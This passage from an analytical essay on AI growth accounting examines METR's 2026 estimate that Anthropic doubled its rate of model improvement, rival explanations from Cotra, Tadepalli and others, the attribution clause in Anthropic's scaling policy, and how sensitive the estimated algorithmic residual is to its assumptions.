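where δ is the fraction of the gap that borrowed ideas close each month. Suppose both the leader and the follower gain 15 ECI points a year and the gap stays at 8 points. If the follower's own research supplies 10 points, borrowing supplies 5, and δ is about 5% a month. If its own research supplies only 5 points, δ is about 10%. The gap is the same in both cases, so secrecy could halve the rate of leakage without changing the gap, provided followers did enough extra research.

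Followers spend heavily on research. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai would not need so much experimental compute if they could simply copy the leading labs. Ideas also flow from followers to leaders, since leading labs read their smaller rivals' papers and hire their staff.

Measuring δ would require several years of data on followers' own research effort and a way to separate borrowed ideas from training on a leader's outputs. If leaders restricted access to their models, followers could do less of that training but could still borrow ideas. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models developers with small budgets catching up through shared efficiency gains, and acknowledges that secrecy could slow this catch-up substantially. In that model, they still catch up in the long run as long as shared progress does not stop completely.

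## Attributing the 2026 speed-up at Anthropic

Outsiders can rarely explain why a lab's progress speeds up or slows down, because labs keep most of their input figures secret. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access to these figures. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that help from AI was the main reason. Critics have mostly disputed how much of the speed-up AI caused.

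### What METR measured

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

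METR's main measure of capability was the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

The estimate depends on which models and methods the analyst uses. METR's other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. When METR added models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests either that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or that its models are less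 tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help other developers move faster. METR and Anthropic researchers were themselves unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

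### Causes other than AI help

In a comment on METR's findings, posted to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation, which is that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI did, but a year later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, even on the public ECI. An April 2026 analysis by Epoch AI supports the part of this argument about reasoning models, finding strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics, apparently driven by those models.

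METR saw Anthropic's figures for reinforcement learning compute, so it could check whether that input had started to grow faster. But if reasoning training gains more per operation than pretraining, a lab that shifts compute towards it will improve faster even if its compute grows no faster. This explanation is also partly compatible with METR's, since reasoning training could have started the acceleration and AI help could have sustained it.

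Anthropic also introduced a larger class of model, Mythos, in 2026. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, refits METR's graph to allow a one-time jump when Mythos arrived. The slope after the jump is 1.63 times the slope before it, or 1.69 times if the change in slope starts ten weeks later. So the jump accounts for part of the factor of 1.9, but most of the acceleration remains. The post also notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring as a major cause, and that another favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

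Later data could help separate these explanations. If reasoning training gave a one-time benefit, the slope would stay constant or fall back. If AI help is the cause, the slope should keep rising as models improve, unless ideas get harder to find just as quickly. The dprkay post suggests that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate, though its author warns that this pattern could be noise.

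### The growth rate and the change in it

Explaining Anthropic's current rate of progress is different from explaining why that rate increased. An input can account for much of the growth before and after the speed-up without explaining any of the acceleration.

The trend since October 2025 rises about 29 AECI points a year, according to dprkay, so the earlier trend rose about 15, the same as the baseline. The table assumes that the AECI responds to training compute as the ECI does in the baseline, and that training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year.

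| Points gained per year | From training compute | From algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | 9.8 | 5.2 | 15.0 |
| After October 2025 | 9.8 | 18.7 | 28.5 |
| Change | 0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

Training compute still accounts for about a third of the growth after October 2025, but for none of the acceleration. METR's figure of 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of Anthropic's total progress. If that figure is right, AI added 10.8 points a year, or 38% of current progress.

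The same distinction applies to research inputs, since steady growth in research effort produces only steady growth in A. Even if experimental compute is essential to all algorithmic progress, it could account for some of the acceleration only if it rose above its earlier trend.

### Cotra's calculation from progress to labour

Doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour if other inputs stay on trend. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that increase by working backwards from the doubling. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

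| Step | Elasticity used | Required increase |
|---|---|---|
| From effective compute to A | 1 for both A and T | A grows 2 to 3 times as fast |
| From A to research labour | about 0.5 each for labour and experimental compute | 4 to 9 times the labour |
| Keeping up the faster pace | β above zero, so ideas get harder to find | perhaps 10 times the labour |

The calculation starts from effective compute, A × T. Since T keeps growing at its old rate, A has to supply all of the acceleration. If overall progress speeds up by a factor m, and algorithms supplied a share s of the earlier growth, then

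new growth of A ÷ old growth of A = 1 + (m − 1) ÷ s

Cotra's central range is 2.5 to 3, which fits a share between two thirds and one half when m is 2. She widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. With the baseline's 35% share, A would have to grow 3.9 times as fast.

Cotra then assumes that the growth rate of A depends equally on labour and experimental compute, with an elasticity of 0.5 for each. If experimental compute stays on its earlier trend, labour must rise by the square of the required speed-up, which is a factor of 4 to 9. Applying the same two steps to METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers gives a factor of only 2.6 to 3.2.

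The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. After a period of faster growth, A is higher than it would otherwise have been, so each further improvement takes more work. The number of human staff still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to supply ever more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the uplift needed today is perhaps tenfold, though substantially more or less is plausible.

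That adjustment could be much larger. If A's log growth rises from 0.80 to 2.00 a year, keeping it there requires 6.25 times the labour at first. After six months, A is 1.8 times its old trend. If β is 0.5, the required labour is then 11 times its old trend, close to Cotra's figure. It is 33 times if β is 1.37, the value implied by the baseline's return to research with no loss from duplicated work. An uplift of ten is therefore consistent only with fairly mild diminishing returns or a much shorter period of faster progress.

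Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models. Thomas Kwa's estimate for METR (2026), based on code output in the second quarter, was about 2.5. Staff have better models now, but surveys have overstated uplift before, so their figure of 12 is weak confirmation.

### Adding experimental compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions whether experimental compute stayed on trend. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so a lab has good reason to give them more compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute for experiments may still have grown faster than trend.

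He uses Greenblatt's formula, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by K. The lab will add experimental compute, E, until the value of the extra progress equals its cost:

value of progress × 0.45 × (K × L)^0.55 ÷ E^0.55 = marginal cost of compute

If the value of progress and the marginal cost stay constant, E must rise in proportion to K. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. In logs, 55% of that gain comes from labour and 45% from compute. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80% and so attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to compute and 20% to other causes.

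The same reasoning lowers Cotra's estimate. If both inputs rise together, a 2.5-fold increase in the growth of A requires 2.5 times the labour instead of 6.25 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. This makes it much easier to reconcile a modest uplift with a doubling of progress.

The result depends on the marginal cost of compute. A lab that wants more experiments may have to pay higher prices for chips, serve fewer customers or shrink its training runs, so each additional unit of compute is likely to cost more. If marginal cost rises as E^η, the log increase in compute is 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + η) times the log increase in labour. The table shows how rising marginal cost changes the division of METR's 80%.

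| Rise in marginal cost when compute doubles | Log increase in compute, relative to labour | AI's share of the acceleration | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 44% | 36% |
| 1.5-fold | 0.48 | 57% | 23% |
| 2-fold | 0.35 | 62% | 18% |
| 4-fold | 0.22 | 68% | 12% |

According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, AI's share of the speed-up reaches 80% if marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. The equation gives a similar figure, 2.4-fold, but only if compute accounts for the other 20% and nothing else contributed. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even if marginal cost rises 4-fold, because faster researchers then achieve less without more compute.

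Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic was slow to move compute into research. For AI to account for 80% of the speed-up, the lab would need to have made less than a third of the optimal shift after a full year, which he finds hard to believe. He also rejects a much higher weight on labour, because labs spend less on staff than on research compute. But spending shares are a poor guide to the value of speeding up each researcher, so low spending on staff is weak evidence against a high weight on AI uplift.

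### What the compute bill suggests

Tadepalli's split assumes that Anthropic adjusted its budget well, and does not use a measured increase in its research compute. Public spending figures allow a rough check. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending at $433 million in 2023 and at an annualised rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 was $6.8 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and development.

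Between 2023 and 2025, spending grew about 4-fold a year. At that rate, it would have risen from its mid-2025 level to about $32 billion by the third quarter of 2026, so actual spending was about 1.24 times the trend. If research kept its 60% share, research compute was also 1.24 times its trend. With a weight of 0.45, that made research 10% faster, which is about a tenth of the log increase needed for a 2.5-fold speed-up. Tadepalli's proportional increase would have required about $49 billion a year for research alone, more than Anthropic's total compute spending.

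These figures make a full proportional increase unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. If research's share of compute rose from 60% to 75%, compute would account for about a fifth of the speed-up. The 2025 estimate is speculative, includes final training runs, and may not cover the same costs as the later figure.

The scarcity of chips suggests a rising marginal cost. Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on Anthropic's compute, but money doesn't help if suppliers have no chips to sell. According to the Barlark summary, METR found no significant bottleneck in experimental compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli reads this as a sign that Anthropic could keep adding compute, but the finding is equally consistent with Anthropic having already planned for enough.

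Anthropic has proposed that labs publish how they allocate compute. A series of figures starting before October 2025 would show directly whether research compute had risen above its trend, which the single week of figures released so far does not.

### Who gets credit for induced compute

If Anthropic bought more experimental compute because AI made its researchers faster, economists would call that compute an induced input. Standard growth accounting would credit the resulting progress to compute, just as it credits capital with the growth from technology-driven investment in Hulten's example.

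METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% may therefore measure different things. According to the Barlark summary, Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the extra compute that AI led the lab to use. Suppose AI multiplies labour by 2.5 and the lab increases experimental compute by the same factor. The table shows how fast research would go, relative to its old pace, under different conditions.

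| AI help | Experimental compute | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 2.5 times the old trend | 2.5 times |
| Available | Held to the old trend | 1.7 times |
| Removed | 2.5 times the old trend | 1.5 times |
| Removed | Back to the old trend | 1.0 times |

A regulator can estimate the effect of a limit on research compute by comparing the first row with the second. The limit would remove 45% of the speed-up, measured in logs, which Tadepalli's accounting captures. If AI stopped helping with research, the immediate effect would be the difference between the first and third rows. The lab would then want less compute and adjust its budget, so the eventual effect would be the difference between the first and last rows. By that comparison, all of the speed-up is due to AI.

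Crediting AI with induced compute requires a rule about which purchases to include. Anthropic also buys compute because customers pay for Claude and its investors expect them to pay more. If every chip bought with that money counted as an effect of AI, nearly all of the company's compute growth would qualify, including growth from before AI agents could do useful research. A narrower rule is to count only the compute that Anthropic would not have bought if its researchers still worked at their old speed. That is the right amount for studying whether AI research speeds itself up, but estimating it requires a model of the company's choices.

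### The attribution clause in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks, makes attribution part of a safety threshold. According to Cotra, in the version that took effect in July 2026, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the doubling is plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

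METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning about this risk in its May review of the company's February risk report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the argument did not account for how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the document's private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Given this uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is almost no help in judging whether the speed-up had reached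 a factor of 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

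Anthropic changed its position within days. In a securities filing in early November, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the speed-up can be either observed or expected.

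Tadepalli's argument, published 18 days later, shows that the attribution clause is ambiguous. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and we divide the extra 0.9 according to his shares, AI's direct effect alone would make progress 1.4 times as fast, or 1.7 times with the compute it induced. Neither reaches two, so a clause requiring AI alone to double the pace of progress would not yet apply. Cotra's summary describes a weaker test, in which the whole speed-up must reach two and AI must be a plausible explanation for it.

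Even under the weaker test, a lab could attribute a speed-up to compute that it bought only because AI had made its researchers faster. A lab with many chips could then stay below the threshold for longer than a lab with few, even though its research was accelerating more. Counting AI-induced compute purchases as part of AI's effect would prevent this.

Regulators could also limit induced compute. Tadepalli argues that his result favours rules restricting research compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes such rules and illustrates them with a company that cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%. With total compute and labour unchanged, a weight of 0.45 on compute implies that algorithmic research would slow by about 42%. The slowdown would be larger if the limit also covered the compute that runs AI research agents, because the company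 would then lose labour as well as experiments.

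## How far the residual moves when assumptions change

The estimate that such a limit would slow algorithmic research by 42% depends on an assumed weight of 0.45, and most other results in growth accounting for AI depend just as heavily on assumptions. This is easy to see in the baseline, which has only three inputs: an index that rises 15 points a year, a slope k of 6.5, and training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year. Together they imply that A grows 2.2-fold a year.

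### One assumption at a time

Each row after the first changes one input and keeps the other two at baseline. The last column assumes research effort triples every year.

| Assumption changed | Log growth of A | Yearly growth of A | Algorithms' share of progress | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.80 | 2.2-fold | 35% | 0.73 |
| k = 5 | 1.50 | 4.5-fold | 50% | 1.36 |
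| k = 8 | 0.37 | 1.45-fold | 20% | 0.34 |
| Training compute grows 3-fold | 1.21 | 3.4-fold | 52% | 1.10 |
| Training compute grows 6-fold | 0.52 | 1.7-fold | 22% | 0.47 |
| Index rises 12 points | 0.34 | 1.4-fold | 19% | 0.31 |
| Index rises 18 points | 1.27 | 3.5-fold | 46% | 1.15 |

The residual moves this much because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. Effective compute grows at a log rate of 15 ÷ 6.5, or 2.31, and training compute accounts for 1.50 of that, which leaves 0.80. A 10% error in the 2.31 is 0.23, or 29% of the residual.

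Lowering the slope k from 6.5 to 5 has two effects. Compute explains fewer of the 15 index points, so the remainder rises from 5.2 points to 7.5, and each remaining point is worth more compute. Both effects appear in the estimates that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives for different Llama families. The best models gained 0.26 ability units a year at constant compute using the Llama 2 slope of 0.20, and 0.40 using the Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12. Dividing the larger gain by the smaller slope raises the estimate from 4-fold to 20-fold.

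The ranges for the index are also moderate. The same paper estimates that the best models' ability rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67, or about 11 to 16 ECI points). That sampling error alone would move the growth of A from 1.2-fold to 2.6-fold. The choice of models can change the result more. Epoch AI finds that the best non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year, which would mean that A nearly halved annually. As with the slower rise before April 2024, the slope or the compute growth must be wrong for that group.

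Productivity estimates from national accounts can be just as sensitive to assumptions. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of Chinese TFP growth. One uses official output figures and finds growth of 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004. The other uses a dataset that puts China's 1978 output higher, and finds growth close to zero.

### The partial derivatives

Write G for the index points gained in a year, t for the log growth of training compute and a for the log growth of A. Then

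a = G ÷ k − t

and the partial derivatives give the effect of a small error in each input.

| Input | Derivative of a | Value at the baseline | Effect on a of a 1% increase in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index growth, G | 1 ÷ k | 0.15 | +2.9% |
| Slope, k | −G ÷ k² | −0.36 | −2.9% |
| Log growth of compute, t | −1 | −1 | −1.9% |

The 2.9 in the last column is 1 divided by algorithms' share of progress, 0.35. The smaller the residual's share, the more an error in output growth is magnified in the residual. Solow's residual was seven eighths of the growth he studied, so a 10% error in output growth would have changed it by only about 11%. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's recent progress seems easier to decompose than its earlier progress. If the index rises 28.5 points a year while compute stays on trend, algorithms' share is 66% and the magnification falls to 1.5.

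Derivatives can also show whether a data revision matters. Epoch AI revised its score for GPT-5.2 from 152.0 to 153.3. If an analyst measures progress over the one year ending with that model, the revision adds 0.20 to the log growth of A, a quarter of the baseline residual. Over three years, it adds only 0.07 a year.

The derivative with respect to k gives a poor approximation for larger errors. It predicts that moving k by 1.5 in either direction changes a by 0.53, but lowering k to 5 adds 0.69 and raising it to 8 subtracts 0.43. A symmetric range for the slope therefore produces a range for A that extends further on the high side.

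Comparing two periods avoids some of these errors. If an analyst understates the log growth of compute by the same amount in both periods, the error cancels out of the change in a, but an error in k does not. If index growth doubles from 15 to 30 points while compute stays on trend, the log growth rate of A rises to 3.9 times its earlier value when k is 6.5, 3.0 times when k is 5 and 6.1 times when k is 8.

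### Errors that offset and errors that compound

A low slope raises the residual, and fast compute growth lowers it. A grows 4.5-fold with k at 5, 1.7-fold with compute growing sixfold, and 3.3-fold with both changes.

Two errors can also have a common cause, and then the table's rows can mislead. Suppose that training compute really grows sixfold a year, but outsiders' estimates show 4.5-fold. The true log growth is 19% higher than the estimate. If the mistake affects only the recent trend, the table is right and A grows 1.7-fold. But if outsiders have understated differences in log compute by the same proportion in the data behind the slope, the regression has spread the index gains over too little compute, and k is 19% too high. The correct slope is about 5.5, and

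a = 15 ÷ 5.46 − 1.79 = 0.96

so A grows 2.6-fold. Correcting the compute data raises the residual instead of lowering it.

Other errors push A in the same direction, so their effects compound. The baseline's slope, k, is probably too high, and Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that capability had recently risen without much growth in training compute. If k is 5 and compute grows only threefold, A grows 6.7-fold, three times the baseline figure. If k is instead 8 and the index gains 12 points, A does not grow.

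An analyst can check any proposed growth rate for A by working backwards to the slope it requires:

k = G ÷ (a + t)

If the gain is 15 points a year and compute grows 4.5-fold, threefold growth in A requires a slope of 5.8, and tenfold growth requires 3.9. The 60-fold rate at the top of the range in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* requires a slope of 2.7, lower than the slope for each of the three Llama families. That rate describes followers catching up to the frontier and would be hard to reconcile with the frontier's trend.

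### When a weight matters

At the second level, the uncertain numbers include the weights on research inputs. Suppose a lab's experimental compute grows 3.3-fold in a year. The table shows the log growth of research effort for two weights on labour, with the remaining weight on compute.

| Growth of research labour | Labour weight 0.4 | Labour weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.08 | 1.00 |
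| 10-fold, with AI help | 1.64 | 1.97 |

When labour grows 2.5-fold, the choice of weight hardly matters, because staff and compute grow at similar rates. When AI help makes labour grow tenfold, the same choice has four times the effect and the opposite sign. The general rule is

change in log growth of R = change in labour's weight × (log growth of labour − log growth of compute)

The gap between the two growth rates is −0.28 in the first case and 1.11 in the second. If labour also grew 3.3-fold, the gap would be zero and the choice of weight would not affect the result.

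This rule makes small, fast-growing inputs the hardest to handle. If research inference compute grows 60-fold while staff grow 2.5-fold, moving a weight of 0.1 from staff to inference adds 0.32 to the log growth of R, about as much as the table's shift of 0.3 between labour and experimental compute.

In ordinary conditions, the weights matter much less to the return to research than the first residual does. The return is a divided by the log growth of R, so a 1% error in either changes it by about 1%. With staff growing 2.5-fold, moving labour's weight from 0.4 to 0.7 raises the baseline return from 0.74 to 0.80. Moving k from 8 to 5 quadruples it. (The tenfold case is a surge, so the steady-growth formula for the return does not apply to it.)

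Epoch AI argues that existing estimates of the return should rise several-fold if growth in A is tenfold, its best guess, instead of threefold. If the growth of research effort is unchanged, the return, calculated as a ratio of log growth rates, rises by a smaller factor of ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or 2.1. Epoch AI's 80% interval for annual growth in A, from 2-fold to 50-fold, gives returns between 0.6 and 3.6 if research effort triples every year. Epoch AI also points out that these calculations attribute too much of the gain in A to research if growing training runs produced much of it.

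### The calibration of self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues derive their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, 15% more research effort per ECI point, from the condition

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × k > 1

with a return of 1 and k at 6.5. They leave the recent surge in coding inference out of R, partly because its share of spending is probably still low and partly because their growth rate for A comes from a 2024 study.

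They compare the threshold with a gain of about 9% per point and conclude that progress was not sustaining its own acceleration. The 9% comes from spreading the fourfold gain from the Anthropic staff survey over 16 points (ln 4 ÷ 16), and it assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent Claude Code.

The threshold has a simpler form. The return is a divided by the log growth of R, and k × a is the number of index points that algorithms add each year, so

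threshold = log growth of R ÷ index points a year from algorithms

The right side is the extra research effort that an algorithmic point has required. Progress can sustain its own acceleration if each point adds at least as much research effort as it required.

The next table shows the threshold recomputed with two alternative values, tenfold growth in A and a slope of 4, which is close to the average for the Llama families. Research effort triples in every case. The third column gives the index growth that each set of assumptions implies if training compute grows 4.5-fold.

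| Assumptions | Return to research | Implied index growth | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues (A 3-fold, k = 6.5) | 1.00 | 17 points | 15% |
| A 10-fold, k = 6.5 | 2.10 | 25 points | 7% |
| A 3-fold, k = 4 | 1.00 | 10 points | 25% |
| k = 4, with A refitted to 15 points (9.5-fold) | 2.04 | 15 points | 12% |
| Baseline (A 2.2-fold, k = 6.5) | 0.73 | 15 points | 21% |

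If A grows tenfold, the conclusion reverses, because 9% exceeds the new threshold of 7%. A slope of 4 strengthens the conclusion. But neither change alone is consistent with an index that rises about 15 points a year. With a slope of 4, that rise implies that A grows 9.5-fold, so the two changes belong together. Combined, they put the threshold at 12%, which is above 9%, so the original conclusion holds. Changing one number in a calibration without refitting the others can therefore produce a reversal that the data don't support.

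The 9% is at least as uncertain as the threshold. Epoch AI now puts the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 at 15.9 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 90% interval for that gap is roughly 13 to 19 points, which implies 7% to 10% per point. The survey was about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the gain and the point gap don't cover quite the same range of models. Gaps between neighbouring models are noisier still. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate their threshold with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were one point apart in their data. In Epoch AI's later figures the gap is 1.8 points, and the two models' intervals overlap.

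A fourfold gain in researchers' productivity also raises research effort less than fourfold, because researchers are only one of the inputs. With Greenblatt's labour weight of 0.55, the 9% falls to about 5%. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the productivity gain doubled from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, each of those points added 17% to researchers' output. Before adjusting for labour's weight, that is above the original threshold.

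### Which statements survive

The index gain is 12, 15 or 18 points, the slope is 5, 6.5 or 8, and compute growth is 3-fold, 4.5-fold or 6-fold, which gives 27 combinations. All the statements below are true of the baseline. The last two again assume that research effort triples every year.

| Statement | Combinations in which it holds |
|---|---|
| A grew | 25 of 27 |
| A at least doubled each year | 17 of 27 |
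| Training compute contributed more than algorithms | 19 of 27 |
| The return to research is below 1 | 16 of 27 |
| A gain of 9% per point is below the threshold | All 25 in which A grew |

The last statement holds by a narrow margin. With a slope of 5, 18 points a year and threefold compute growth, the threshold is 8.8% and the unrounded gain is 8.7%. The statement also depends on research effort having tripled. If effort grew more slowly, every threshold would be proportionally lower.

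The finding that research productivity falls is more robust. If A grows at a steady rate while R triples each year, research productivity falls by two thirds a year, whatever the slope. With the inputs in the table of labour weights, it falls by 63% to 66% without AI help and by 81% to 86% with it. But a noisy pair of years can reverse even this result. If the index rises 12 points in one year and 18 in the next, the log growth of A rises 3.7-fold, and research productivity appears to increase by 23%.

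Some combinations are much more plausible than others, so these counts are not probabilities. An analyst can get a proper range by assigning a distribution to each input, allowing for correlated errors, and recomputing the account for many random draws. If the ranges above are 90% intervals with independent errors, combining them with the partial derivatives gives yearly growth in A between about 1.0-fold and 4.9-fold. Setting all three inputs to their least favourable values, and then to their most favourable, would give a much wider range, from a fall of a quarter to 12-fold growth, because it assumes that all three errors push the result in the same direction.

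Percentiles are safer than a mean and standard error for summarising ratios. Erdil and colleagues refitted their model to 100 resampled versions of the American TFP data. Their best estimate of the return to research was about 0.25, but its standard error was 17.4, because a ratio can become very large when its denominator is close to zero. Excluding the few samples with a negative λ reduced the standard error to 0.056. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration has the same problem. It is 21% in the baseline and 49% if the index rises 12 points a year. It grows without limit as the index gain falls towards 9.8 points a year, where compute alone explains all the progress.
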